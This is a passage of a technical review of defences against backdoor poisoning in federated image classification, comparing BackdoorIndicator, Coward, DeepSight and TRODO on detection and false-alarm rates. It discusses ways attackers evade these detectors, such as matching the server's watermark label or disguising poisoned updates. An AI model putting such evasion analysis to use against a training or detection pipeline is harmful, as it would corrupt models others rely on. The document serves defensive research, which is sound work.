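*MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) compared BackdoorIndicator with its own detector, which looks for unusually sensitive neurons in the returned weights. The simulations trained on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and moderately uneven data (alpha 0.9). Each round had 20 clients, four of them malicious. The probe sets were CIFAR-100 and GTSRB, a collection of traffic-sign photographs.

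The simulations included three attacks. Model replacement enlarges poisoned updates so that they dominate the average. In CerP, several attackers tune a trigger while keeping their models close to the clean ones. 3DFed disguises its poisoned models and uses feedback from earlier rounds to adjust the disguise.

| Attack | Probe images | TPR | FPR | Global ASR | Global ASR, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
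| Model replacement | Traffic signs | 97.5% | 0.0% | 9.3% | 99.7% |
| Model replacement | CIFAR-100 | 90.0% | 0.0% | 10.3% | 99.7% |
| CerP | Traffic signs | 37.5% | 0.6% | 71.9% | 93.7% |
| CerP | CIFAR-100 | 47.5% | 0.6% | 72.0% | 93.7% |
| 3DFed | Traffic signs | 0.0% | 53.8% | 96.7% | 96.8% |
| 3DFed | CIFAR-100 | 0.0% | 17.5% | 97.9% | 96.8% |

The results for 3DFed contradict Li and Dai, who reported a TPR of 98.3% and a global ASR of 6.7% against the same attack with the same share of malicious clients. In Wan and colleagues' simulation, every update that the server rejected was clean. Li and Dai did not test CerP, but they argued that BackdoorIndicator would catch it because its triggered images are still out of distribution. The result for CerP contradicts that prediction.

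Wan and colleagues suspect that the coexistence effect breaks down when an attacker constrains the training of the poisoned model, and they say Li and Dai validated it only for unconstrained training. That is true of Li and Dai's single-network experiment, but their federated simulations included the constrained attacks PGD and 3DFed itself, so something else must differ between the two simulations. Wan and colleagues' client data were more even, although Li and Dai's tests at alpha 0.9 show no sign of a collapse. The implementations of 3DFed may also differ, particularly in how well the attack adjusts to feedback.

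Wan and colleagues' percentages are all multiples of 1/40 for poisoned updates and 1/160 for clean ones, up to rounding, which suggests that they cover only ten rounds. With so few rounds, the exact rates for CerP are uncertain, but zero detections in 40 attempts is incompatible with a true rate near 98%. Wan and colleagues also had an interest in showing that their own method was better. Until someone runs both implementations of 3DFed against the same server, it is safest to assume that BackdoorIndicator's performance against disguised updates is unreliable.

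Li and Dai's result for another coordinated attack, the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it adds little to the results for ordinary groups of attackers. In DBA, each malicious client trains on one piece of a trigger, and the attacker later uses the whole trigger. BackdoorIndicator caught 98.6% of these updates and held global ASR to 4.8%. However, *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) showed in 875 paired simulations that DBA's reported strength comes mostly from its larger number of attackers and much less from splitting the trigger. Li and Dai's undefended runs fit this finding. With 40% of the clients malicious, global ASR was 87.1% for the split trigger and 89.2% for the whole one.

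Lian and colleagues also found that models trained on pieces of the trigger often respond to a single piece. The best piece typically achieved 86% of the full trigger's ASR, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. None of the 15 published evaluations they audited, including Li and Dai's, measured whether individual pieces still worked under the defence. BackdoorIndicator accepted so few poisoned updates that probably few pieces survived, but the published ASR covers only the full trigger.

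### Independent tests of false alarms

Tan, Li and Shin (2025), in *Defending against Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Using Differential Privacy*, used the planted task with Li and Dai's default settings and then added random noise to the merged model. On CIFAR-10, global ASR was 12.6% for a pixel pattern and 9.3% for an edge-case backdoor, close to the 15.5% and 12.1% that Li and Dai obtained without noise. Tan and colleagues measured only ASR and main-task accuracy, so their results are some evidence that the method protects the model, but not evidence about its error rates. They caution that the planted task may fail if triggered images are not out of distribution relative to the target class.

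The most damaging results come from *BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that runs many attacks and defences under common conditions. Its CIFAR-10 federation had 100 clients, ten of which took part in each round, and used an alpha of 0.5. A tenth of the clients were malicious, and the server sampled them at random instead of including one in every round. The attack began after the model had converged. *BackFed* reports the TPR and the precision (the share of rejected updates that were poisoned).

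| Attack on CIFAR-10 | TPR | Precision | Global ASR | Global ASR, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed pixel pattern | 66.6% | 10.7% | 81.6% | 58.2% |
| DBA | 100.0% | 13.7% | 2.1% | 37.8% |
| Edge-case | 99.2% | 13.6% | 24.4% | 46.6% |
| A3FL | 93.5% | 12.9% | 17.2% | 96.9% |
| IBA | 99.3% | 13.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The high TPRs mean very little given the precision. Dao and colleagues computed both figures over the rounds with at least one malicious client. With random sampling, about 15% of the updates in such rounds should be poisoned. A server that rejected everything would therefore have a TPR of 100% and a precision of about 15%, and four of the five rows are close to that. In rounds without any attackers, Dao and colleagues measured an FPR of 99.1%. Main-task accuracy was 61.3%, compared with 70.7% to 74.1% for the other five detectors in that comparison.

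Here the detector did worse than guessing on the fixed pixel pattern, the attack on which Li and Dai had their best result. Its precision of 10.7% is below the share of poisoned updates in the round, so the server rejected clean updates at a higher rate than poisoned ones. As with FLAME's mistaken rejections, this gave the remaining poisoned updates more weight in the average, which would explain why global ASR rose from 58.2% to 81.6%.

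IBA and A3FL pose a separate problem because they optimise the trigger against the model. Dao and colleagues observed that an optimised trigger could reach an ASR of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had poisoned any model. Such a trigger exploits features that the clean network already associates with the target class, so even a perfect detector of poisoned updates could not stop it completely. Tan and colleagues also had this kind of case in mind, because an image with those features may have little in common with the planted probe images. However, nearly every update in these runs was rejected, so they cannot show whether IBA preserves the planted task.

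Dao and colleagues do not explain the near-total rejection. One possible cause is the server learning rate, a factor by which some servers scale down the averaged update. They set it to 0.1 for every defence that uses one. If they applied it here, each round would have added the planted task at full strength but removed only a tenth as much of it as the full averaged update would. If the labels also stayed the same from round to round, the association would have grown until a single client's training could no longer erase it. Li and Dai's algorithm does not scale down the clients' averaged update.

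In the same benchmark, the method had the opposite problem on FEMNIST, a dataset of handwriting from 3,550 writers, and missed most of the poisoned updates. Its TPR was 24.0% to 42.7% across the five attacks, and the precision figures imply an FPR of only 10% to 12%. FEMNIST has 62 classes, so planted labels may fade faster than on CIFAR-10, which would lower the scores of both clean and poisoned models. DeepSight, which plants nothing, caught 93.7% of the poisoned updates in three of these five attacks. In Li and Dai's 48 attacks on CIFAR-10, however, it never caught more than 10.4%.

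On CIFAR-10, BackdoorIndicator's FPR was zero in Wan and colleagues' model-replacement tests, between 15% and 41% in Li and Dai's 48 attacks, and apparently close to 100% in Dao and colleagues' benchmark. All three teams used a ResNet-18. Clean models' scores evidently depend heavily on how the federation trains, and a threshold that worked in one simulation can reject almost every client in another.

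## Federated simulations: a planted mark that poisoned updates erase

Li and colleagues attribute many of BackdoorIndicator's false alarms to OOD prediction bias. They designed Coward so that a high score counts as evidence that a client is benign, and they ran both methods in the same simulated federation.

### How a clean model reaches the 95% line

With 800 probes and ten classes, a clean model that classifies every probe as "cat" is right on the 80 probes labelled "cat", so its overall accuracy is 10%. But BackdoorIndicator uses the accuracy on the best class, which is 100%, so the server rejects the update and records "cat" as the attacker's target.

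The labels have nothing to do with the probe images, so a model that never learned them is right about 10% of the time overall, however its answers are distributed. But if it calls 60% of the probes cats, it will be right on about 60% of the probes labelled "cat". Without any planting, the server therefore rejects a clean model only if it puts at least 95% of the probes in one class, and few clean models are that extreme.

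Planting lowers that bar, because clean clients forget the labels only partly. Suppose a clean model still gives the planted label to a share r of the images in every class, and calls a share b of the remaining images cats. Its accuracy on the images labelled "cat" is about

a_cat = r + (1 − r) · b.

A lean of b = 90% is enough to reach the 95% threshold if the model has kept half the labels, and b = 75% is enough if it has kept 80% of them. Moderate memory and a moderate lean can therefore cause a rejection together when neither would alone.

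Li and colleagues examined five client models with EMNIST probes. Some clean models approached or passed 95% accuracy on a class even when the server had planted nothing. With planting, false alarms increased, and in some cases a clean model had high accuracy on several classes at once.

Li and Dai attribute the increase to a stronger bias, but part of it is probably the model's memory of the planted labels. A model that has learned nothing about random labels cannot pass 95% on two classes, since the shares of probes it assigns to each class add up to 100%. A clean model that passes 95% on several classes must have retained some of the planted labels. Lighter planting should reduce this memory, as it did in their tests, but it won't help with a model that would label every probe a cat regardless of planting.

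### What planting does to the bias

Li and colleagues followed one client's model across many rounds. Without planting, the model stayed biased towards the same class, but with BackdoorIndicator's planting, the class with the highest accuracy changed repeatedly. Across all 100 clients, planting made the bias larger and more variable. They suspect the random labels are the cause, because two handwritten sevens that look almost the same may be labelled "frog" and "truck" in the planted task, which gives the network no consistent rule to learn.

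The stable lean towards one class without planting fits *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, which describes predictions on unfamiliar inputs drifting towards the class frequencies in the training data. If that happens here, a client whose photographs stay the same should return a model that predicts the same class most often each round. A server could in principle estimate this lean for a particular client, but not once planting makes the most-predicted class change from round to round.

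Li and colleagues describe networks as confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* presents this as the prevailing belief but cites contrary evidence from Hendrycks and Gimpel, who found that classifiers tend to be less confident on such inputs. If most of the biased answers are low-confidence, a server could remove some of the bias by ignoring low-confidence answers, but this would fail if the biased answers are confident.

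A lean towards one class is also hard to notice without looking at the whole probe set, because one letter "k" classified as a cat looks like any other wrong answer. *Exactness at Inference* calls networks that fall back on a constant output more dangerous in some respects than networks whose outputs grow without limit, because a plausible constant arouses less suspicion.

### One round with a planted mark

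Coward keeps BackdoorIndicator's general procedure but changes what the server plants and how it reads the result. For a CIFAR-10 federation, the server takes 1,000 handwritten digits from EMNIST and labels every 0 "airplane", every 1 "car", and so on through the ten classes. This labeling rule, π, is arbitrary, but it stays the same in every round, and a network can learn it from the shapes of the digits.

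The server also adds a trigger to a fifth of the digits, by default WaNet's slight warping of the whole image. It labels all of these with a single class m, by default class 8, which is "ship" in CIFAR-10. This link between trigger and label is the mark, which Li and colleagues call a watermark. Starting from the global model G, the server minimises

L(w) = Σ CE(f(x_i; w), π(y_i)) + Σ CE(f(T(x_j); w), m) + λ · ‖w − G‖.

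Here f(x; w) is the model's output for image x, CE is the cross-entropy loss, y_i is the digit in image x_i, and T(x_j) is an image with the trigger added. The first sum trains the model on the fixed pairing, the second trains it on the mark, and the last term keeps the weights near G. Planting takes five iterations, compared with 200 steps in BackdoorIndicator. The server saves and swaps the batch-normalisation statistics as it does in BackdoorIndicator.

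The ten clients then train the marked model on their own data. When the updates come back, the server runs the marked digits through each returned model w_k and computes

s(w_k) = the share of marked digits that w_k classifies as m.

The method relies on the collision effect, in which a backdoor with a different target class erases the mark. It rejects an update if the score is below 5%. With 200 marked digits, a client passes if its model still classifies a little more than ten of them as ships.

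In one test, Li and colleagues used the same ten clients in every round and had one start attacking after 20 rounds. Its score dropped almost to zero, while the nine clean clients' scores stayed high. Without the batch-normalisation swap, the clean clients lost much of the mark too. In the more realistic simulation, with ten clients drawn at random from 100, the attacker's score again fell almost to zero. Most clean scores were above 50% but varied widely.

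### Why the bias does less harm to Coward

Li and colleagues give three reasons why Coward resists OOD prediction bias, and they are not equally convincing. They argue that high accuracy no longer counts against a client, so the bias stops misleading the detector and sometimes even helps it. This holds only if the model is biased towards the mark's own label. A clean model that labels every probe "cat" labels none of the marked digits "ship", so it scores 0% and is excluded from the average, as it would be under BackdoorIndicator.

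In one illustration, Coward accepted a clean model whose predictions had collapsed into a single class, but that class happened to be 8 (ships), the same as the mark's. If such collapses are equally likely to land on any of the ten classes, Coward would reject nine in ten of these clean models.

The argument about the trigger is better because the network links the warping directly to "ship" (class 8), so the background digit matters less. In one clean model with a mild bias towards class 9, marked digits were still mostly classified as class 8. In another with a stronger bias, class 8 was still the most common answer for them. The trigger therefore still works under some bias, and the 5% threshold allows its effect to weaken considerably.

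Their remaining reason is that the fixed pairing reduces the bias itself. They measured bias as the standard deviation, across classes, of the share of probes a model assigns to each class. It is zero if the probes are spread evenly over ten classes and about 0.3 if one class receives them all. Coward had the lowest bias, lower even than a federation with no planted mark, and BackdoorIndicator had the highest. Among clean models, BackdoorIndicator most often rejected those with high bias. Part of Coward's low bias follows from its design, since a model that remembers the fixed pairing will spread ten kinds of digit over ten classes. But BackdoorIndicator also spreads its labels evenly, so the consistency of Coward's labels probably accounts for the difference.

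The pairing may also help in a way that the paper does not discuss. Under the default settings, an ordinary handwritten 8 also has the label "ship". If the marked images include each digit equally often, a client model that has lost the trigger but kept the pairing will still classify about 10% of them as ships, which is twice the threshold. A client is therefore rejected only if its model assigns almost all the marked digits to some other class, which a successful backdoor causes and ordinary training seldom does.

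### Head-to-head results

In the main comparison, one attacker planted a pixel pattern in every round from 1,000 to 1,200. The attacker targeted class 0 and trained at the same learning rate as the clean clients. Both methods used the same probe images.

| Dataset | Alpha | BackdoorIndicator TPR | BackdoorIndicator FPR | BackdoorIndicator global ASR | Coward TPR | Coward FPR | Coward global ASR |
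|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.9 | 97.5% | 23.0% | 9.4% | 99.0% | 3.9% | 10.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.6 | 94.0% | 26.1% | 35.3% | 99.0% | 9.2% | 9.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 93.0% | 31.0% | 24.2% | 99.0% | 9.6% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.3 | 76.0% | 43.6% | 46.8% | 98.0% | 8.6% | 1.0% |
| EMNIST | 0.3 | 96.0% | 45.6% | 10.2% | 98.0% | 8.3% | 10.0% |

On CIFAR-10 at alpha 0.3, BackdoorIndicator discarded about 558 of the 1,800 clean updates and Coward about 173. Coward also held global ASR at the level of a clean model in every row. Although Coward kept more clean updates, its main-task accuracy on CIFAR-10 was slightly lower, at 90.4% to 90.8% compared with 91.2% to 91.5% for BackdoorIndicator.

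Both planted methods handled unequal data much better than FLAME did. When alpha dropped from 0.9 to 0.3, FLAME's TPR fell from 97.0% to 5.0% on CIFAR-100 and from 100% to 9.0% on EMNIST.

The full results only partly fit the explanation that BackdoorIndicator's false alarms come from clients with lopsided data. If so, its FPR should rise as alpha falls. It did on CIFAR-10, but on EMNIST it fell from 57.8% at alpha 0.9 to 45.6% at 0.3, whereas Li and Dai had found more false alarms on EMNIST when the data was more unequal. Coward's FPR rose with inequality on all three datasets. Li and colleagues attribute its remaining false alarms to clients with very skewed data, whose training erases more of the mark.

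In harder tests, the attacker used a faint blended trigger and half the learning rate. Coward detected at least 94.5% of the poisoned updates on every dataset with each of four training methods, and its FPR stayed below 10%. BackdoorIndicator did worst on CIFAR-10 against Neurotoxin, with a TPR of 52.5% and a global ASR of 79.1%. Its TPR against Chameleon was higher, at 87.0%, although Chameleon had been the hardest of the four to detect in Li and Dai's tests.

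Against Chameleon on CIFAR-10, BackdoorIndicator protected the global model better than Coward, even though it missed more poisoned updates. BackdoorIndicator let through 26 of 200, and global ASR was 8.4%. Coward let through 11, and global ASR was 26.1%. The timing of the misses may explain the difference. On EMNIST, Coward missed only one of the 200 Chameleon updates, but global ASR was 15.4%, compared with 0.1% or less for the other three training methods. A single update can hardly have that much effect unless the server accepted it near the end of training.

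All these figures come from Coward's own paper. BackdoorIndicator performed much better in its own paper's simulations than in Dao and colleagues' later benchmark, so Coward's advantage needs an independent test too.

### Several attackers

Like BackdoorIndicator, Coward evaluates each model separately and doesn't need an honest majority. Li and colleagues tested it with up to 70% of clients malicious. Depending on the run, the attackers all planted the same backdoor, split one trigger among themselves (DBA), or worked independently with different triggers and target classes.

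| Attackers | Share of clients | BackdoorIndicator TPR | BackdoorIndicator FPR | BackdoorIndicator global ASR | Coward TPR | Coward FPR | Coward global ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same backdoor | 50% | 99.1% | 16.3% | 12.2% | 100.0% | 8.2% | 9.9% |
| Same backdoor | 70% | 99.4% | 44.6% | 40.5% | 100.0% | 11.2% | 10.5% |
| Split trigger | 70% | 98.8% | 15.8% | 11.9% | 100.0% | 11.2% | 10.3% |
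| Independent | 30% | 97.8% | 39.4% | 11.0% | 98.7% | 7.1% | 10.1% |
| Independent | 50% | 93.7% | 38.2% | 32.6% | 98.5% | 15.0% | 10.1% |
| Independent | 70% | 81.3% | 14.0% | 66.7% | 86.2% | 14.6% | 24.7% |

According to the paper's text, Coward's TPR is above 99% throughout, but this is wrong for all three rows with independent attackers. The last row shows a real weakness. FoolsGold, which looks for clients with similar updates, caught every attacker in the coordinated runs but fewer than 40% of the independent ones.

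In the second row, BackdoorIndicator caught 99.4% of the poisoned updates, but the global ASR still ended at 40.5%. With seven attackers and three clean clients in a round, an FPR of 44.6% leaves fewer than two clean updates on average, so one missed poisoned update makes up more than a third of the new model. Li and colleagues suggest that the server's own planting also helps preserve a backdoor once it is in the global model. In each round, BackdoorIndicator trains on unfamiliar images with every label, including the attacker's, and the coexistence effect does not depend on who does the training.

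### Probe images and planting strength

Part of Coward's lead on CIFAR-10 comes from the choice of probes. The main comparison used EMNIST, but Li and Dai's default for CIFAR-10 is CIFAR-100, and their method does better with it. When Li and colleagues varied the source, they obtained these false positive rates:

| Task | Probe images | BackdoorIndicator FPR | Coward FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 14.2% | 6.7% |
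| CIFAR-10 | EMNIST | 24.0% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Random noise | 57.4% | 12.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 44.6% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | EMNIST | 34.0% | 5.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | Random noise | 60.0% | 4.4% |
| EMNIST | CIFAR-10 | 57.8% | 2.2% |
| EMNIST | CIFAR-100 | 58.7% | 1.5% |
| EMNIST | Random noise | 73.5% | 4.8% |

On CIFAR-10, switching from EMNIST to CIFAR-100 probes cuts the gap between the two methods from 16.7 percentage points to 7.5. Li and Dai had measured almost the same benefit for their method, a fall from 32.3% to 22.4%, so this effect seems reliable. Coward therefore produces roughly half as many false alarms on this task as a well-configured BackdoorIndicator.

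On the other two tasks, no choice of probes eliminates the gap. But BackdoorIndicator's FPR of 44.6% on CIFAR-100 is well above the 15.8% to 23.9% that Li and Dai reported with the same probe source, and it is not clear why.

Noise gave BackdoorIndicator its highest FPR on all three tasks. A drift towards a constant output would produce this result, and *Exactness at Inference* argues that a network outputs little more than its built-in default when the input is sufficiently distant. But similarity to the task doesn't fully explain the FPR. For CIFAR-100, handwriting gave a lower FPR than CIFAR-10's photographs, which resemble the task far more closely.

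Noise has no natural classes, so when Coward used noise, the server could not teach a fixed pairing like "every 7 is a horse". The FPR still stayed at 12.7% or below, which suggests that detection depends mostly on the trigger. Li and colleagues also shifted the pairing, so that each digit took the label of a class a few places further on, and the FPR stayed between 2.4% and 3.0%. None of those runs replaced the pairing with random labels, which would have measured its contribution directly.

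Coward's FPR on CIFAR-10 varies from 2.4% to 7.3% across runs at what appear to be the same default settings, so small differences in these tests mean little. Very weak planting has a larger effect. Using one training iteration instead of five raised the FPR from 3.3% to 11.6%, and using 200 planted images instead of 1,000 raised it from 4.2% to 23.7%. Only 40 of the 200 images carry the mark, so acceptance depends on whether a model gets two or three of them right.

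BackdoorIndicator had fewer false alarms when the server planted its task more lightly. The difference from Coward arises because BackdoorIndicator flags clients that keep the planted association, while Coward flags clients that erase it. Clean clients easily erase a faint association, so BackdoorIndicator passes them and Coward flags them. The same reasoning suggests that an association too strong to erase would make BackdoorIndicator reject every client and Coward accept every client, including attackers. If a scaled-down server average caused the near-total rejection in Dao and colleagues' benchmark, Coward might miss attacks there.

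Five iterations were not too many in these simulations, and they reduced main-task accuracy only a little. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 90.4% even without the penalty that keeps the weights near G, whereas BackdoorIndicator had lost almost nine percentage points without it.

The false-alarm rate also depended somewhat on the attacker's trigger. Across six designs for the server's mark, Coward's FPR was 4.6% to 12.0% against pixel and blended triggers, and 7.3% to 17.3% against a semantic one. It is unclear why the trigger would affect clean clients. Perhaps some of them hold correctly labelled photographs containing the natural feature used as the semantic trigger, and training on these disturbs the mark.

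### The choice of mark label

The default label, 8, is a favourable choice. Li and colleagues kept the attacker's target at class 0 and tried nine labels for the mark on CIFAR-10 at alpha 0.9.

| Mark label | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 9.2% | 6.5% | 10.4% | 5.1% | 10.1% | 5.6% | 13.6% | 4.0% | 17.8% |

Label 8 has the lowest FPR of the nine labels. The average is 9.1%, and label 9 gives 17.8%, which is higher than BackdoorIndicator's 14.2% with CIFAR-100 probes at the same alpha. Coward's main results all use label 8, so they may be somewhat better than a server should expect from a label picked at random.

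The reason for the spread is uncertain. A client with very few truck images trains its model away from predicting "truck", which could erase a mark aimed at that class. If the random division of CIFAR-10 left many clients short of truck images, label 9 (truck) would cause more false alarms in this simulation but perhaps not in another. The best label would then depend on the clients' data, which the server cannot see.

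The table has no entry for label 0, the attacker's target. The coexistence effect implies that the mark should survive for that label, in which case the poisoned model would score at least as high as a clean one and the server would accept it. This is an inference that no published run has tested.

If this is right, an attacker who picks one of ten target classes at random has a one in ten chance of escaping detection. The average TPR over many attackers would still be close to 90%. But because Coward uses the same label throughout training, the one attacker in ten who escapes would get past the server in all 200 rounds, and the others in almost none.

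The run with 70% independent attackers may contain an example. About seven attackers with different targets took part in each round. If one of the seven aimed at class 8, Coward could catch at most six in seven, or 85.7%, and the measured TPR was 86.2%. The match could well be a coincidence. BackdoorIndicator's TPR also dropped in that run, and a clash with Coward's label cannot explain that drop.

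A server could change the label every round, which Li and colleagues mention as future work. An attacker with a fixed target would then match the label in about a tenth of the rounds, and the server could catch it in the rest. But some of those rounds would use labels with high false positive rates. Remnants of the previous mark, which point to a different class, might also interfere with the new one.

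They also propose checking both planted associations, the mark and the fixed pairing, at once. A poisoned model with target "ship" should also classify unmarked digits as ships, so the pairing would expose it even though the mark looks intact. But the clean model in their illustration, whose predictions had all collapsed into class 8, would look the same. The server would again have to distinguish a backdoor from OOD prediction bias, the problem that Coward was meant to avoid.

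### An attacker who imitates the mark

Li and colleagues tested an attacker that imitated the mark, which required guessing its label. When the attacker changed its guess every five rounds, the server caught 99.5% of the poisoned updates. When it changed its guess every round, the server caught 62.5%, and the global attack success rate reached 22.9%, compared with 10.1% for an ordinary attacker.

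They attribute the lower TPR to correct guesses. That can't be the main reason if the guesses were random over ten classes, because about 20 of 200 would be right on either schedule. The server accepted one poisoned update on the slower schedule and 75 on the faster one, so wrong guesses must have helped too. With a threshold of only 5%, an update may pass if anything keeps the model from assigning nearly all the marked digits to the attacker's class, and constantly changing labels could have that effect. A higher threshold might catch more of these updates, but with more false alarms.

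Li and colleagues consider the attack a failure because the imitation conflicts with the attacker's own backdoor and weakens it before the server receives the update. Their argument is reasonable when the attacker's target label differs from the mark's label. If the two labels are the same, the attacker doesn't need an imitation, and the conflict that protects the server does not arise.

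## Model collections: reading responses without planting anything

BackdoorIndicator and Coward both retrain the global model before every round to plant an association that the server later checks. This retraining reduces accuracy somewhat, and an attacker can try to erase or imitate the association. A server can avoid both problems by skipping the retraining and examining how each returned model responds to unfamiliar inputs, but it then needs some other property that differs between poisoned and clean models. Researchers can look for such a property outside a federation, in collections of models they trained themselves, because they know which of those models are poisoned.

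### DeepSight's comparison with the global model

DeepSight, an early method of this kind, does work inside a federation. Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *DeepSight*, started from a side effect of training. When a client trains on many examples of one class, the model's probability for that class also rises slightly on unrelated inputs. The server can therefore measure the change on inputs that mean nothing. It generates 20,000 random input vectors s_m, runs them through the returned model w_k and the global model G, and computes for each class c

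d_c(w_k) = (1 / 20,000) · Σ f_c(s_m; w_k) / f_c(s_m; G),

where f_c is the probability that a model gives to class c. A value of 1.3 for "truck" means that the client's model gives trucks 1.3 times the probability that G does, averaged over the random inputs. Dividing by G's output removes any lean that all the clients inherited from G. It does not remove a lean that comes from the client's own data, so a clean client with mostly trucks can produce the same pattern as an attacker whose target is "truck".

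Rieger and colleagues used these ratios only to help group clients with similar training data. The grouping also used two measurements of the output layer's weights and biases. To decide which models are poisoned, they looked at how much each class's weights changed in that layer, which gives a rough count of the classes that were common in the client's data. A model is suspicious if its count is no more than half the median, and the server rejects a whole group if at least a third of its models are suspicious.

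This rule assumes that the target class dominates the attacker's data. In one test on network traffic, the filter missed every poisoned update when only 5% of each attacker's data was poisoned, and 6 of 25 when the share was 8% or 10%. The attack still failed, because DeepSight also shrinks large updates before averaging them.

DeepSight did much worse in later tests. Over Li and Dai's 48 attacks on CIFAR-10, its TPR averaged 4.9% and its FPR 6.1%, so it was slightly more likely to reject a clean update than a poisoned one. In Li and colleagues' main comparison on the same dataset, where a single attacker planted a plain pixel pattern, the TPR was 57% to 74% and the FPR was 45% to 60%. Rejecting updates at random would give equal rates, so DeepSight was not much better than chance. Against stealthier single attackers, the TPR was 39% to 78% and the FPR 37% to 64%. When attackers made up 30%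 to 70% of the clients, DeepSight did worse than chance, catching at most 5.6% of the poisoned updates while rejecting 12% to 79% of the clean ones. It did better on handwriting in Dao and colleagues' benchmark, so it does not always fail. All these tests measured the complete filter, so they are weak evidence about the output ratios themselves.

### How TRODO scores a model

*Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, deciding whether a single finished classifier of unknown origin contains a backdoor. Its method, TRODO, changes an OOD image slightly in the direction that most raises the model's confidence and measures the increase, regardless of which class the model assigns to the image.

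If the defender has some clean training images, TRODO first distorts them harshly by warping them, rotating them, and cutting out patches and pasting them elsewhere, in random order. The results resemble the training images in colour and texture but no longer show a normal object. A variant called TRODO-Zero needs no training data and applies the same distortions to about 1,000 photographs from Tiny ImageNet, a public collection with 200 classes. The distortion still matters because some of those classes may also occur in the model's training data.

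The confidence score c(x) is the highest probability that the model gives to any class for image x. With ten classes it lies between 0.1 and 1, and an image that the model cannot place should score near 0.1. TRODO then takes ten steps that each change the image so as to raise this score:

x_next = Π( x + a · sign(∇c(x)) ).

The gradient ∇c(x) gives the direction in which to change each pixel, and a is the step size. If a step takes the image further than ε from the original, Π moves it back to that distance. This is projected gradient descent applied to pixels; some of the attackers in the federated simulations applied it to a model's weights.

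If x_i* is the final version of image x_i, the detection score is the average rise over all N images:

S = (1/N) · Σ [ c(x_i*) − c(x_i) ].

The radius has to be small, because large changes would make any model confident. Mirzaei and colleagues set it to the size of the smallest change that raises a clean reference model's average confidence on the probe images to 0.5. On a ten-class task, this raises the clean model's confidence by about 0.4 and should raise a backdoored model's by more. TRODO derives its threshold from the same reference model.

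### Blind spots

Mirzaei and colleagues expect a larger rise because a backdoored network has learned to be confident about any image that contains the trigger. They argue that this distorts the network's decision boundaries and creates "blind spots", regions where it treats OOD inputs as members of a familiar class. To check this, they added the attackers' triggers to OOD images, including random noise. The backdoored networks became much more confident than clean networks did, whichever kind of trigger they had learned. A defender cannot repeat this test without knowing the trigger, so TRODO searches for any small change that has a similar effect.

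The search may not find the trigger or anything like it. Small, well-chosen changes can make clean networks confident too, so TRODO needs a clean model for comparison. Backdoored models score higher, which is evidence that such changes raise their confidence more easily, but it does not establish that the search reached a region the trigger created.

TRODO should be less vulnerable to OOD prediction bias because it measures the rise in confidence. It does not treat a clean model as suspicious just because the model classifies every probe as a truck. If the model's confidence is already 0.9, it can rise by at most 0.1, so the model will probably pass. The same limit applies to a poisoned model that already assigns many OOD images to the target class with high confidence, so TRODO can measure only a small rise.

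### Two theorems about sensitivity

Mirzaei and colleagues support their explanation with two theorems about how far a small change to the input can raise a model's output h. For inputs from a distribution P and changes of size at most α, the average rise is

R(P) = E[ max h(x + δ) − h(x) ] ≈ α · E‖∇h(x)‖,

where the maximum is over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ α, and the approximation holds for small α.

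One theorem is about distance from the training data. Take the training distribution P and shift its moments of a single order by an amount s. Order one means the averages of the input features, order two the averages of their squares and products, and so on. For the shifted distribution P_s,

R(P_s) ≥ α · ( |s| · M − B ),

where M depends on the model's higher derivatives and B is the size of its average gradient on the training data. For a given model, the guaranteed sensitivity therefore grows in proportion to the shift, once the shift is large enough to outweigh B. The proof uses a Taylor expansion, so it needs a smooth model.

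This theorem applies equally to clean and backdoored models. To tell them apart, a defender needs probe images that produce a large difference between the two, and high sensitivity in both does not help. The theorem is therefore consistent with TRODO working better with images near the training data, even though it might seem to favor images as far from that data as possible.

The other theorem concerns the backdoor. Suppose we use least squares to fit a model to n clean examples, whose labels follow a linear rule without noise, and m poisoned examples, each with a trigger t added and the attacker's target value y_c as its label. As n grows, R(P) is at least a constant times (m/n) · ‖t‖, so more poisoned examples or a larger trigger should make the model more sensitive. Mirzaei and colleagues give proofs for a linear model, h(x) = w · x, and for a two-layer network, which they approximate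 by a linear expansion around its starting weights.

The linear case can be worked out directly. The gradient of w · x is w, so the sensitivity is α‖w‖. Suppose that the input features have mean zero and unit variance and are uncorrelated, and write r for m/n and T for ‖t‖. The fitted weight in the direction of the trigger is then

w_t = (w*_t + r · T · y_c) / (1 + r + r · T²),

where w*_t is the corresponding weight in the rule behind the clean labels. When r and T are small, the backdoor adds about r · T · y_c, which is proportional to the product in the theorem. When T is large, however, w_t shrinks towards y_c / T, because a large trigger needs only a small weight to produce the target value. The growth with trigger size therefore stops at some point, although the theorem states no such limit. The published proof multiplies lower bounds on the sizes of a matrix and a vector, and this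 does not guarantee a lower bound on the size of their product.

A linear model also has the same gradient at every input, so it cannot have blind spots. The theorem shows at most that a backdoor can raise a model's sensitivity in general. It doesn't show whether the increase is larger on OOD images than on ordinary ones.

In practice, the amount of poison made little difference to TRODO's accuracy. When Mirzaei and colleagues raised the share of poisoned training data from 1% to 10%, average accuracy went from 88.8% to 90.7%, with a peak of 91.6% at 5%. These results are compatible with a lower bound, but they show no sign that sensitivity grows in proportion to the poison. An attacker therefore gains little by poisoning sparingly.

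### Results on labelled models

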